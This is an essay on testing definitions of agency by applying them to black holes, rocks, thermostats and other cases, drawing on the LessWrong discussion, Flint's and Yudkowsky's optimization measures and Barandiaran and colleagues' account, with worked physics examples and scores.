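# Testing definitions of agency on black holes, rocks and thermostats

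## What the test asks and where it comes from

An agent, in the ordinary sense, is a system that acts towards goals. People and dogs are agents, but rocks are not. People disagree about thermostats, which turn the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it warms up. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of agency, the property that makes a system an agent, hoping to make the ordinary sense exact. Any such definition implies an answer for any system, including systems its author never thought about. A definition can therefore be checked easily by applying it to a system whose status seems obvious and seeing whether anybody could accept the result.

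In 2024 a commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members often write about rationality and artificial intelligence, described a version of this test as a personal rule of thumb. The commenter assesses a proposed definition of agency by asking whether it would class a black hole as an agent. The commenter was thinking mainly of definitions that circulate on the forum, and chose black holes because they tend to meet them, especially those that equate agency with optimization or compression.

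The comment appears under owencb's 2024 post *Decomposing Agency*, which starts from the lack of an accepted formal definition of "agent" in the field and splits agency into goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation and the ability to plan. A reader, edbs, replied with a different account, in which an agent is first of all a lasting boundary, and the outside can affect the inside only through that boundary. edbs excluded rocks because they have no interior, a claim the commenter questioned. The commenter was also unsure what the account implied for a black hole, but guessed, with very low confidence, that it would count as an agent. edbs answered with a qualified yes, labelled as speculation. A 2020 exchange in this literature had already discussed a black hole in a galaxy, but the 2024 comment made the example into a general test.

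"Optimization" here has a broad meaning. *The ground of optimization*, an essay that many of these discussions start from, treats an optimizing system as a closed physical system that contains both the thing being improved and whatever improves it. Roughly, such a system ends up in a small range of states from a wide range of starting points. A black hole looks like a candidate because gas, dust and whole stars fall in and the result is always the same kind of object. The commenter did not explain the point about compression, but a plausible reading is that some definitions require a system to reduce a rich input to a short summary, and physicists can describe a black hole from outside with very few numbers. A theorist who defines optimization can accept both results and hold that agents are only one special type of optimizer. The results become a problem when someone offers the definition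 of optimization as a definition of agency.

The commenter offered three possible explanations for the black hole's success and did not choose between them. There may be something wrong with the intuitive notion of agency, in which case the definition survives and ordinary judgement has to change. There may instead be something wrong with the attempts to define agency rigorously, in which case the definition needs repair. Or black holes may really be agents, of a special physical kind that the laws of nature supply ready-made. Both the definition and ordinary judgement could then stand, and the list of agents would get longer. The commenter therefore treated a positive verdict on a black hole only as a reason to look harder at the definition.

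### Why anyone wants a definition

Researchers want a definition of agency partly because goals are very easy to attribute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and points out that an observer can describe every system with outputs as if it had one. A rock on a slope has the "goal" of rolling down, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the "goal" of setting the room to 20°. The underlying puzzle comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked by what principle anyone could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. The paper's field is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Agents are among its basic objects, so the field needs an answer to Dennett's question. The paper also cites the psychologist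 Michael Tomasello, who would make agency the first principle of psychology.

A second motive for the test comes from arguments about the risks of AI. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reduces one such argument to the premises that transformative AI systems will be agentic and that such agentic systems will seek power. The first question it raises is what it means for a system to be an agent. If the definition is loose enough to include black holes and thermostats, the first premise becomes easy to grant, but the second loses its support, because nothing about a thermostat suggests that agents in general seek power. The argument needs both premises to be plausible under the same meaning of "agent", and a definition that includes such things is unlikely to make them so.

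Some researchers go further and treat the lack of a definition as a danger in itself. *We are confused about agency* examines its title phrase, a common refrain in the research culture that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that for years studied the mathematics of agents. People usually offer the refrain as a reason to delay building advanced AI until the mathematics is further along. The essay's author belongs to that culture and is unsure whether the refrain is true. Testing definitions on black holes and rocks is one of the more concrete ways to find out, since researchers who understand agency well should at least be able to explain why they do or don't count something as an agent.

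Existing definitions of agency disagree, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) compares several of them. The biologist Michael Levin has argued that even memories can count as agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence describes "simple reflex agents", which act on what they currently perceive by fixed rules, a class broad enough to include a thermostat. The philosopher of action Harry Frankfurt stressed reflection on one's own motives, which a thermostat lacks and a dog probably lacks too. The 2025 paper adopts a stricter notion based on utility, because this is the form of agency behind human decisions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) is more permissive and reviews different kinds and levels of agency. If agency comes in levels, some of the disagreement over thermostats is about which level the word should refer to.

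### What a counterexample can show

A full definition of agency has the form "a system is an agent if and only if it has property D." This means both that everything with D is an agent and that every agent has D, and a single counterexample can refute either claim. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by plucking a chicken and carrying it into the lecture room. In the story, the Academy then added "with broad nails" to the definition, which excluded the chicken without adding any insight into human beings. Definitions of agency can be patched in the same way.

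The plucked chicken is a *false positive* because it meets the definition even though people wouldn't ordinarily count it. A black hole or a rock that meets a definition of agency would also be a false positive, at least until someone makes the case that it is an agent. A *false negative* is a system that people would ordinarily consider an agent but that the definition excludes.

A definition of agency can correctly exclude black holes and rocks and still be useless. For example, if an agent is anything that produces speech, then neither a black hole nor a rock is an agent, but a loudspeaker is (a false positive) and a dog isn't (a false negative). A definition on which nothing is an agent would exclude the loudspeaker too. The test therefore also needs *positive controls*, systems such as a person or a dog that almost everyone calls agents and that a good definition must include. The term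 comes from laboratory work. A chemist who tests water for lead also tests a sample known to contain lead, and if that result is negative, the chemist can't trust the other negative results.

Some definitions give a score instead of a yes or no. The same errors then show up in the ranking. If a measure gives a dog 0.6 and a black hole 0.9, no cut-off can count the dog as an agent and exclude the black hole.

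One objection to this test is that a technical term need not follow ordinary use. In physics, a person who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, and nobody treats this as a refutation of the definition of work. A definition of agency could depart from ordinary use in the same way, and some do. But a theorist who defines "agent" by stipulation cannot assume that what people already believe about agents still holds, for example that they pursue their goals by new means when the old ones fail, or that they may resist interference. The theorist has to prove each of those beliefs from the definition. Most authors want to keep the beliefs, so the counterexample is a fair test of their definitions.

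Black holes avoid some drawbacks of rocks and thermostats as test cases. Critics do use rocks. In the discussion of *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, another LessWrong post, one reader used a rock to challenge the idea that a clear boundary makes an agent. But rocks are such an obvious objection that authors often add a clause to exclude them, as edbs did, and getting the rock right is then weak evidence for the definition. Thermostats have a different drawback, because some definitions deliberately count them as agents. A black hole has no designer, no evolutionary history, no sensors and no known part that stores a goal, so few people would call it an agent before hearing an argument. Unlike a rock, though, it conspicuously grows, settles back into shape after a disturbance, and changes the motion of everything near it.

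### The physics the test needs

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can get out. This definition works for most purposes, but physicists, like theorists of agency, do not agree on an exact one. In *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole*, Curiel traced recurring disagreements between physicists to people from different fields using their own definitions without saying so. Astronomy's report on this work, *A philosopher asked physicists* (2019), gives his conclusion that the ambiguity may be acceptable and may even help research. This is only slightly reassuring for theorists of agency, because astronomers with different definitions still agree fairly well on which objects in the sky are black holes, while theorists of agency do not agree on whether a thermostat is an agent.

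The edge of the region is the event horizon. For a black hole that does not spin, its radius is r = 2GM/c², where M is the mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a radius of about 3 kilometres. The horizon is a boundary in spacetime with no material surface. Relativity strictly defines it as the boundary between events from which light will eventually escape and events from which it never will, so it depends on the whole future. General relativity predicts that an astronaut crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special.

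Matter and light that cross a black hole's horizon add to its mass, and the horizon's radius grows in proportion. Doubling the mass doubles the radius and quadruples the surface area.

At a distance, a black hole's gravity is the same as that of any other body of equal mass, so it doesn't suck in everything around it, as is commonly thought. If a black hole of one solar mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would freeze but keep orbiting at 150 million kilometres. Orbits behave differently only very close to the hole. Around a non-spinning black hole, stable circular orbits end at three times the horizon radius, which is about 9 kilometres in this example. Gas from further out generally has to lose angular momentum before it can fall in, usually through friction in a disk around the hole. Orbiting bodies also lose energy by giving off gravitational waves, but the Earth loses only about 200 watts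 this way and would take something like 10²³ years to spiral in. For these reasons, a black hole in a galaxy doesn't pull in most of the galaxy.

Once a black hole has settled down, general relativity describes it from outside using only its mass, electric charge and spin. A black hole made from hydrogen and one made from iron look identical if those quantities match. When something disturbs a black hole, such as a merger with another, the horizon rings briefly and then returns to the smooth shape determined by its mass, charge and spin. The mass stays at its new total rather than returning to its old value.

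In 1974 Stephen Hawking used quantum theory to calculate that a black hole should give off faint heat radiation, at a temperature that falls as its mass rises. For one solar mass the temperature is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero. The radiation that fills the universe is far warmer, at 2.7 degrees, so a black hole of that size currently absorbs more than it emits. In a universe colder than the black hole, it would take roughly 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. Nobody has observed this radiation from a black hole. The theory also implies that a black hole amplifies any departure from balance with its surroundings, whereas a thermostat corrects it. A black hole slightly above the mass at which it would be in balance cools, absorbs more and grows heavier still, while one slightly below that mass heats up and shrinks faster.

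According to course notes from Ohio State University, it is still unknown what happens to the information "lost" when a black hole evaporates, and whether quantum gravity changes the black hole's structure as far out as the horizon. Any conclusion about whether a black hole is an agent is therefore provisional if it depends on what the black hole stores inside.

Last, black holes have enormous entropy. Entropy measures how many internal arrangements are compatible with what an outsider can observe, and for a black hole it is proportional to the area of the horizon. A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ in natural units, compared with about 10⁵⁸ for the Sun. On the usual interpretation, this means the three numbers that describe the hole from outside are compatible with about e raised to the power 10⁷⁷ different internal states. Matter that falls in therefore ends up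 in a narrow set of states if the observer counts external descriptions, but in an immense set if the observer counts internal states.

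## How to set up a test

Two people can apply the same definition to a thermostat and get different answers because they have described the thermostat differently. One may mean only the box on the wall, while the other includes the heater and the room. They may also have different periods in mind, such as one evening or the fifty years until the box falls apart. A tester can avoid this by settling the description before applying the definition. Otherwise, a tester who already has an answer in mind can often find a description that produces it.

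### Choosing the cases

Some writers have published lists of cases. Schellinck (2026) drafted the principles about agents in *Common Agent Theory* with people, jellyfish, seeds, viruses, cloth, rocks, tornadoes, windmills, toasters and chatbots in mind. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page, includes a thermostat, a plant, a bottle cap, natural selection, the targeting system of a rocket and an agent that always twitches. Long lists are useful for finding surprises but little help in explaining them, since a toaster and a jellyfish differ in hundreds of ways. To explain a surprise, the tester needs a few cases that each introduce a specific feature.

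A rock is a test case for persistence without action. It stays a rock for millions of years without any upkeep, and if someone pushes it across a flat beach, it stays where it stops. A definition that counts a rock as an agent probably fails to distinguish persisting from acting.

As a test case, a ball in a valley adds a tendency to settle in one state. Wherever the ball starts inside the valley, it rolls down, and friction eventually stops it at the lowest point. Nothing in the ball or the valley measures the ball's position.

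Unlike the ball, a thermostat uses feedback: a sensor measures the temperature, and the reading switches a supply of energy on or off. A tester can show this difference by interfering with the sensor alone, which is impossible with the ball because it has no separate sensor. For example, a warm lamp under the thermostat keeps the heating off in a cold room.

A tornado adds a case in which a flow of energy maintains the object. It lasts only while warm, moist air feeds the storm above it, and most tornadoes die within about ten minutes. Schellinck puts the tornado closer to agency than a rock or a piece of cloth, partly because its size and force would make it hard to destroy. That reason is weak, because a mountain would also be hard to destroy. The tornado's dependence on a continuing supply of energy distinguishes it from a mountain much better.

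A black hole combines growth, a boundary and hidden contents, so if a definition counts it as an agent, the tester can't tell which of these features is responsible. The tester can find out by adding simpler cases, such as a crystal growing in salty water (growth), a soap bubble (a boundary) and a safe that nobody can open (hidden contents). If the crystal also counts as an agent, growth alone is probably enough to satisfy the definition.

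The table sets these cases beside a bacterium and a dog. "Hidden" means that no outside observer can ever inspect the contents.

| Case | Lasts without a supply of energy | Returns to a target after a push | A sensor controls the response | Grows by taking in matter | Clear boundary | Hidden contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on a flat beach | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Ball in a valley | yes | yes, in position | no | no | yes | no |
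| Thermostat, heater and room | the parts do, the control doesn't | yes, in temperature | yes | no | depends on the tester | no |
| Tornado | no | unclear | no | briefly | blurred | no |
| Black hole | yes, for now | in shape but not in mass | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bacterium | not for long | yes, in its chemistry | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dog | not for long | yes, in body temperature | yes | yes | yes | no |

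The sensor column comes closest to separating the bacterium and the dog from everything else. The only exception is the thermostat, which also has a sensor, and this is one reason people argue so much about whether thermostats are agents.

### Fixing the boundary, the variables and the time span

The next step is to say where the system ends. If the thermostat is only the box on the wall, room temperature is part of its surroundings, and the box opens and closes a switch. If the system also includes the heater and the room, it holds its own temperature steady.

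The tester then lists the variables that describe the system. For a black hole, the result depends on whether the list includes internal states as well as mass, charge and spin. The same is true of some everyday objects. For a bottle cap, the result depends largely on whether the description allows water to be outside the bottle.

The time span needs a limit because closed systems run down. *The ground of optimization* acknowledges that over a long enough time there are no optimizing systems, since everything in a sealed chamber ends up as a uniform gas. It suggests either judging a system only up to some time T or assuming an outside power supply. *Defining optimization*, a problem statement by researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of agents), similarly suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a system's path. Whether a black hole counts as growing or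 shrinking depends on the time span, since it would eventually evaporate in a colder universe. A dog also needs a sensible time span, because it does nothing recognisable in a thousandth of a second and will have decayed to dust after a thousand years.

If the definition mentions a target or goal, the tester should write down the target before watching what happens. Otherwise, as *Defining optimization* points out, someone can claim afterwards that the exact outcome was the target.

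### Stating what the definition measures

Authors use "agent" for several different properties, so whoever sets up a test has to state which one it covers. *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists many of them, including searching through possible answers, having an explicit model of the world, hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities, and continuing to work when the surroundings change. A system can have one of these properties without another. For example, a simple chess program searches but can't cope with a new rule, while a thermostat copes with changes in the weather without searching.

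Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), did this preparatory work unusually carefully. They start from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment, and they draw three conditions from it:

- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings and doesn't rely on an observer to do so.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, at least some of the time.
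- *Normativity*: the system regulates its activity by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

The asymmetry condition is difficult to state because physical influence always runs both ways. If S is the state of the system, E the state of its environment and Q the conditions under which they interact, then

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S, E).

These two equations treat the system and the environment alike. Barandiaran and colleagues add a third, Δp = H_T(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q. It means that for some interval T, the state of the system changes the terms of the interaction. They give the example of a cliff diver. A diver and a person who slipped fall in almost the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing to falling.

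The full definition describes a kind of system that could meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. The network also depends on conditions outside it, and it adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

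Barandiaran and colleagues test five cases against the three conditions. A gas in a container fails all three, because only the container holds it together. A cell that lets water pass through its membrane by passive osmosis fails only on asymmetry, and so does a kitten being warmed by its mother. A person with a Parkinson's tremor fails only on normativity, since the movement comes from the person but follows no norm of theirs. A bacterium that swims towards food passes. No case fails on individuality alone, because Barandiaran and colleagues think the other two conditions make no sense without it. The examples also show that the test judges a system in a particular interaction, so the same person is an agent when walking across the room but not when trembling.

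The definition gives fairly clear answers for the five cases above. The rock and the ball have no network of processes that keep one another going. The thermostat has a norm of 20°, but its owner chose it, and the thermostat doesn't depend on the room being warm. The tornado comes closest to meeting the definition, since its rotation and the rising air arguably sustain each other, but it has no obvious means of adjusting its intake when the supply weakens. A black hole needs no upkeep to persist today, and nothing it does counts as a failure. Barandiaran and colleagues make the same point about planets, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

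This is a good result, but a robot that plans skilfully and does nothing to maintain itself would probably fail, and some people would call that a false negative. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) also reports a 2016 criticism by McGregor that the conditions are phenomenological and hard to put into mathematics. Two careful people running a test might therefore disagree about whether one process "depends on" another.

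### Perturbations, scores and positive controls

After fixing the description, the tester perturbs the system and observes what happens. The tester should record the kind and size of each perturbation. *The ground of optimization* describes a self-driving car that recovers after someone moves it to another part of the road but not after someone alters critical code in its computer. The claim that a system recovers from perturbations is therefore incomplete until the tester specifies which ones.

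The ball in the valley shows why the size of the push matters. Suppose the valley is 5 metres deep and the tester sets a solid ball rolling at the bottom. If friction is negligible on the way up, the ball escapes when its starting speed exceeds √(10gh/7), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. At any speed below this threshold, which is about 8.4 metres per second, the ball rolls back.

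A thermostat has a similar limit. If the heater gives 2,000 watts and the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than outdoors, the heater can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. When it is 5° outside, the room recovers to 20° after someone opens and shuts a window. When it is −5° outside, the room never gets above 15°, even if the thermostat works perfectly.

These limits are worth recording as a score, because a plain "yes" omits them. *The ground of optimization* treats optimization as a matter of degree. It compares the ball alone with a ball accompanied by a robot that lifts it over barriers, and the pair withstands more kinds of interference. Schellinck also treats agency as a continuum along which objects can move in both directions. The tester should still record a yes or no, with the cut-off stated in advance, because many definitions are meant to sort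 systems into agents and non-agents.

The positive controls come last, under the same rules. *A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment*, a 2026 post by an independent writer, requires any acceptable definition to cover RNA, bacteria, humans and corporations. That is too demanding for a control, because few people would call an RNA molecule an agent before hearing an argument, so a definition that excludes it has not clearly failed. A dog and a person are safer controls, but they need testing in more than one situation, because a dog under anaesthetic or a person falling off a cliff can fail for reasons unrelated to the definition.

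### The satellite

The result of a test can depend heavily on how it is set up. For example, *The ground of optimization* classifies a satellite orbiting the Earth as a non-optimizing system, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

A satellite in a circular orbit 400 kilometres above the Earth travels at about 7.7 kilometres per second and completes an orbit every 92 minutes. A forward push of 10 metres per second raises the far side of the orbit by about 35 kilometres and makes each trip about 22 seconds longer. If we ignore air drag, the satellite stays in this new orbit, so it fails the test after even a tiny push if the target is the old orbit.

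The result changes if we include the air, which is extremely thin at that height, and make the target "debris on the ground", since much of a small satellite burns up on the way down. Drag takes energy from the satellite, which sinks into thicker air and loses energy faster. Without an engine, it typically comes down in a year or so. The same push of 10 metres per second now delays the fall by only some months. After any single push, the new orbit still passes through the place where the satellite was pushed, so it keeps meeting air at 400 kilometres or lower. As long as the push leaves it below escape speed, about 10.9 kilometres per second at that height, it should come down eventually, and so it converges as reliably as the ball in the valley.

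The answer also depends on the time span, T. A satellite at 800 kilometres can take centuries to fall, so the answer is no if T is ten years and probably yes if T is a thousand years. Adding an engine and fuel changes the answer again, because the satellite can then correct its height and return to its old orbit. Drag, which previously brought the satellite to its target, is now the disturbance.

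The essay is inconsistent here. It later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating loop that nearby paths settle into, and counts the states in the loop as targets. But nearby paths do not settle into an orbit without drag, so the earlier verdict is right for that set-up.

These descriptions are all physically correct, but they give opposite answers about whether the satellite reaches its target after a push. A definition that equates agency with reaching a target would therefore give opposite answers about whether the satellite is an agent.

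### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues say this problem is general. They call the choices behind a verdict a *reference frame*, and argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to one. They start from the 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions by separating adaptivity from normativity. They think each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

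The first condition is individuality, which requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. When a person explores a room with a stick, an observer can reasonably treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the room. Similarly, for a learning program built on a neural network, an engineer can count the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the best available policy can change with this choice.

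To decide whether a system is the source of its action, an observer needs a list of causal variables. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall looks like the source of the rubble if the list begins with the falling wall, but not if it includes the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues rely here on a causal analysis by Kenton and colleagues, who state that finding an agent in a causal model depends on the choice of variables.

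Deciding whether a system has a goal requires a principle that separates meaningful goals from empty ones. Abel and colleagues support this with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a system's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out that the rewards are all zero, and researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Another is Dennett's suggestion that a goal counts when it helps an observer predict the system.

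A test of adaptivity has to specify which changes count. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19° and off at 21° changes its output in response to its input, but its rule never changes. It is therefore adaptive only if changes in output count.

The argument supports the conclusion that a tester has to make these choices before the question has a definite answer. It doesn't establish that the answer for every system changes with the choices, because the four supporting claims cover only "nearly all" agents, "many" systems, or some cases, while the main claim covers any system.

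Even if each condition for agency depends on the frame, it also doesn't follow that agency itself does. A system might have a goal but not adapt in one frame, and adapt but have no goal in another. Both conditions then vary with the frame, but the system isn't an agent in either frame because an agent needs both. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they give no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

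Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is too strong. In physics, speed depends on the frame, but physicists have an agreed rule for converting a speed from one frame to another. Nobody has such a rule for agency, but that doesn't mean every frame is as good as every other. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame and mention predictive power as a possible criterion. If some principle of that kind works, the choice is no longer arbitrary.

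One objection is that a new boundary picks out a new system. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, so different verdicts on them don't conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and answer that their case rests on all four conditions. The answer is fair, but it makes their case depend more on the other three conditions, where their claims are mostly about some or many systems rather than all.

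Barandiaran and colleagues had effectively replied to this sixteen years earlier. They argued that if an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. They concluded that a real agent must draw its own boundary. The processes in a bacterium, for example, depend on one another whether or not anyone is watching, and they stop if the membrane bursts. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) extends this argument, holding that self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium have a special form of causation in which norms take the place of laws. The reply leaves the observer considerably less freedom, but someone still has to decide which processes to examine and how quickly an isolated process must run down.

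Ohmura and colleagues object to any judgement of agency from the outside, though they don't address Abel's paper directly. They say that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that starts an action, and that outside verdicts can vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and being the true originator of one's acts. Thermostats reach only the lowest level, which helps to explain disagreements over them. But Ohmura and colleagues accept that researchers may differ over which level to call "agency", so their approach also leaves that choice open.

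Others accept that agency depends on the observer. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on anthropology and sociology to argue that agency is a status that emerges from social interactions and can change with the observer and the context. They warn that AI companies may have an incentive to promote their models as agents, because doing so can shift blame away from the developers. *a phylogeny of agents*, an online post, applies Abel's claim to ant colonies and asks what kind of agent a colony is. The answer doesn't change which trails the ants walk or which seeds they collect, so observers can disagree about the label and still agree about everything the colony will do.

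### Varying the frame

A tester can use a definition without settling this dispute, by changing the frame and checking whether the verdict changes. Three possible boundaries, two time spans and two targets give twelve frames to try. It is useful to record which single change reverses the verdict. Counting verdicts across frames would be a mistake, because anyone can skew the count by inventing more frames of a kind they favour.

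A definition might count anything that returns to its target after a push as an agent. A rock fails this test on a flat beach but passes on a slope if the target is the foot of the hill, so the result depends on the chosen place and target. Under the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, the rock fails in both places because it has no self-supporting processes. This result is more stable, but a stable result can still be wrong, as when a definition that requires speech excludes a dog whatever the place and target.

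The positive controls also help the tester choose which frames to use. A dog looks inert in a frame that lasts only a thousandth of a second, so the tester learns very little by judging a rock in the same frame. The tester can drop such frames and compare the black hole, the rock and the thermostat only in frames suited to recognising a dog or a person as an agent, adjusting the time span to the pace of each system. If the dog fails the test in every reasonable frame, the definition is at fault.

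## Definitions based on reaching a target state

One way to make "acts towards goals" exact is to look only at where a system ends up, ignoring what happens inside it. By this definition, a system has a goal, or at least something like one, if many different starting points lead to the same narrow result. The test requires only a list of possible states and a way to count them, so it is as easy to run on a rock as on a dog.

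### How improbable the outcome is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a measure that later writers on the subject often start from or argue with. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumed that an agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. To find out how much optimization went into a result, count the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as that result, and compare this number, n, with the number of all possible outcomes, N:

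optimization power in bits = log₂(N / n).

Suppose a librarian wants five books in alphabetical order. Five books can stand in 120 orders and only one is correct, so a correct shelf scores log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. If the librarian makes a mistake and five other orders are at least as good as the result, the score falls to log₂(120/6), or about 4.3 bits. Each extra bit means that the target is half as large. When some outcomes are more likely than others, the score uses probabilities instead of counts.

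The measure can't show that something is an agent, because it takes the agent's preferences as given. A tester who infers the preferences from the result can get a high score for anything. Thirty coin flips produce one of about a billion possible strings, and anyone can claim afterwards that somebody wanted that exact string, which would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by allowing talk of a goal only when it shortens the whole description of events, including the statement of the goal. Stating the string as a goal takes 30 bits, so it doesn't shorten the description. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need a goal either, because "it always lands heads" is already a short description. This safeguard would probably exclude a black hole, because gravity explains what falls in, but it depends on what best predicts a system rather than on where things end up.

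The measure also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, uses a "default distribution", which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. For example, if an unheated room would be comfortable on half of all days, a thermostat that keeps it comfortable every day scores 1 bit. In a colder place, where the unheated room would be comfortable on one day in 32, the same thermostat scores 5 bits. For a black hole, nobody can say what doing nothing would be. If the default is matter scattered at random, the matter is extremely unlikely to all be in one place, so the score is high. If the default already includes the hole's gravity, the matter would fall in anyway, so the score is close to zero.

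### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), objected to related definitions in which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water would count as optimizing for water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would probably evaporate or spill. Filan thinks this is wrong because the cap is just a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing. Abram Demski thought of the example in a conversation with Filan.

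Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's definition does not count the bottle cap as an optimizer, since "a rigid object of this shape" describes the cap more simply than any goal does. Filan was uneasy with this reasoning, because a system with simple, predictable code might still be optimizing, and added the harder case of a liver. A liver is too complicated to describe briefly in physical terms, and if it stopped working, its owner would soon earn nothing. With the rest of the body held fixed, it is hard to think of anything else a liver could do that would make its owner much richer. The definition therefore implies that a liver optimizes its owner's bank balance. Filan would rather say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

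A black hole also meets this definition. Without the hole, the gas that falls into it would stay outside, so under this definition the hole would be optimizing for pulling in gas.

One of Filan's readers suggested treating the cap and the liver as products of real optimizers, a designer and natural selection. This would exclude black holes, since nothing designed or selected them. Filan replied that the reader's wording would also make the Earth's crust the product of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no hotels without the crust. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. People couldn't remove it however hard they tried, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only until someone unscrews it. This comparison suggests looking at how many different circumstances a system can cope with.

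These definitions also produce false negatives. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes a fairly good Go player who thinks carefully about each move and tries to win. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they blunder badly or disappear. Removing the player would make a win more likely, so by the definition the player isn't optimizing for a win, even though a bottle cap counts as an optimizer.

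### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small target set of states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and still does so after perturbations. This definition doesn't require asking what would happen if the system didn't exist. When builders put up a house, for example, the system consists of the builders, their materials and the site. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders replace it and still finish the house.

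Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with the guess x = 1, then repeatedly calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a small step downhill. If somebody overwrites x while the program is running, later steps correct the error and the program still arrives at √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable they were using.

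The essay overstates the basin of attraction by including every number the computer can store. With the step size in Flint's code, 0.001, the program settles at −√2 if x becomes −1. If x becomes 100, the next value is about −3,900 and each later value is further from zero, so the program never settles. A tester should therefore find the edges of a basin by experiment, even in a system this simple.

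Flint checks whether a system still reaches its final state after being disturbed, whereas Yudkowsky measures how improbable that state is. Moving one billiard ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest, so by Flint's definition the billiard table isn't an optimizing system, however improbable the final arrangement is.

The bottle cap fails Flint's definition because the basin and the target set are the same. Water that starts inside the bottle stays inside, and a molecule moved outside doesn't come back. Flint compares this with a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together without moving from a wide range of states into a narrow one. As for the liver, Flint thinks there is often no answer to which part of a system does the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly optimizes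 some things, such as the body's steady state, but not its owner's income.

Flint's answer makes the definition awkward to use for agency, because people who call a dog an agent mean the dog without the garden. If a tester may only judge the whole system, a positive verdict on a galaxy that contains a black hole doesn't show whether the black hole itself is an agent.

Flint defines optimization rather than agency, and uses a tree as an example of an optimizing system that isn't a goal-directed agent. A tree grows towards its full size and can even sprout again from a stump, but no part of it optimizes the rest. According to a later review of the essay, the class of optimizing systems is wide enough that it would include runaway global warming and a hypothetical bubble of altered vacuum that expands through space. The review suggests adding learning to get from optimization to agency.

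The same review argues that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin can't remove its tendency to reach the target. This is correct if the list of states includes everything a tester might disturb, but many descriptions leave things out. For example, a ball's position and speed describe it well until someone builds a wall across the valley. Testing only different positions and speeds wouldn't show whether the ball still reaches the target with a wall in the way.

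### Scores for the test cases

Because the definition compares the sizes of two sets, a tester can turn it into a score in the same units as Yudkowsky's:

score in bits = log₂(basin size / target size).

The counts in these examples are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A rock placed at any of 1,000 spots on a flat beach stays there, so the basin and the target set both have 1,000 members and the score is 0 bits. A room with 64 possible temperature levels, 2 of which are in the thermostat's target range, scores log₂(64/2), or 5 bits. A ball that can start at any of 1,024 positions in a valley and always ends at the lowest one scores 10 bits.

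Ten bodies near a black hole, each in one of 1,000 positions, have 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible arrangements. If the black hole captures all ten, only one arrangement is left, so the score is about 99.7 bits.

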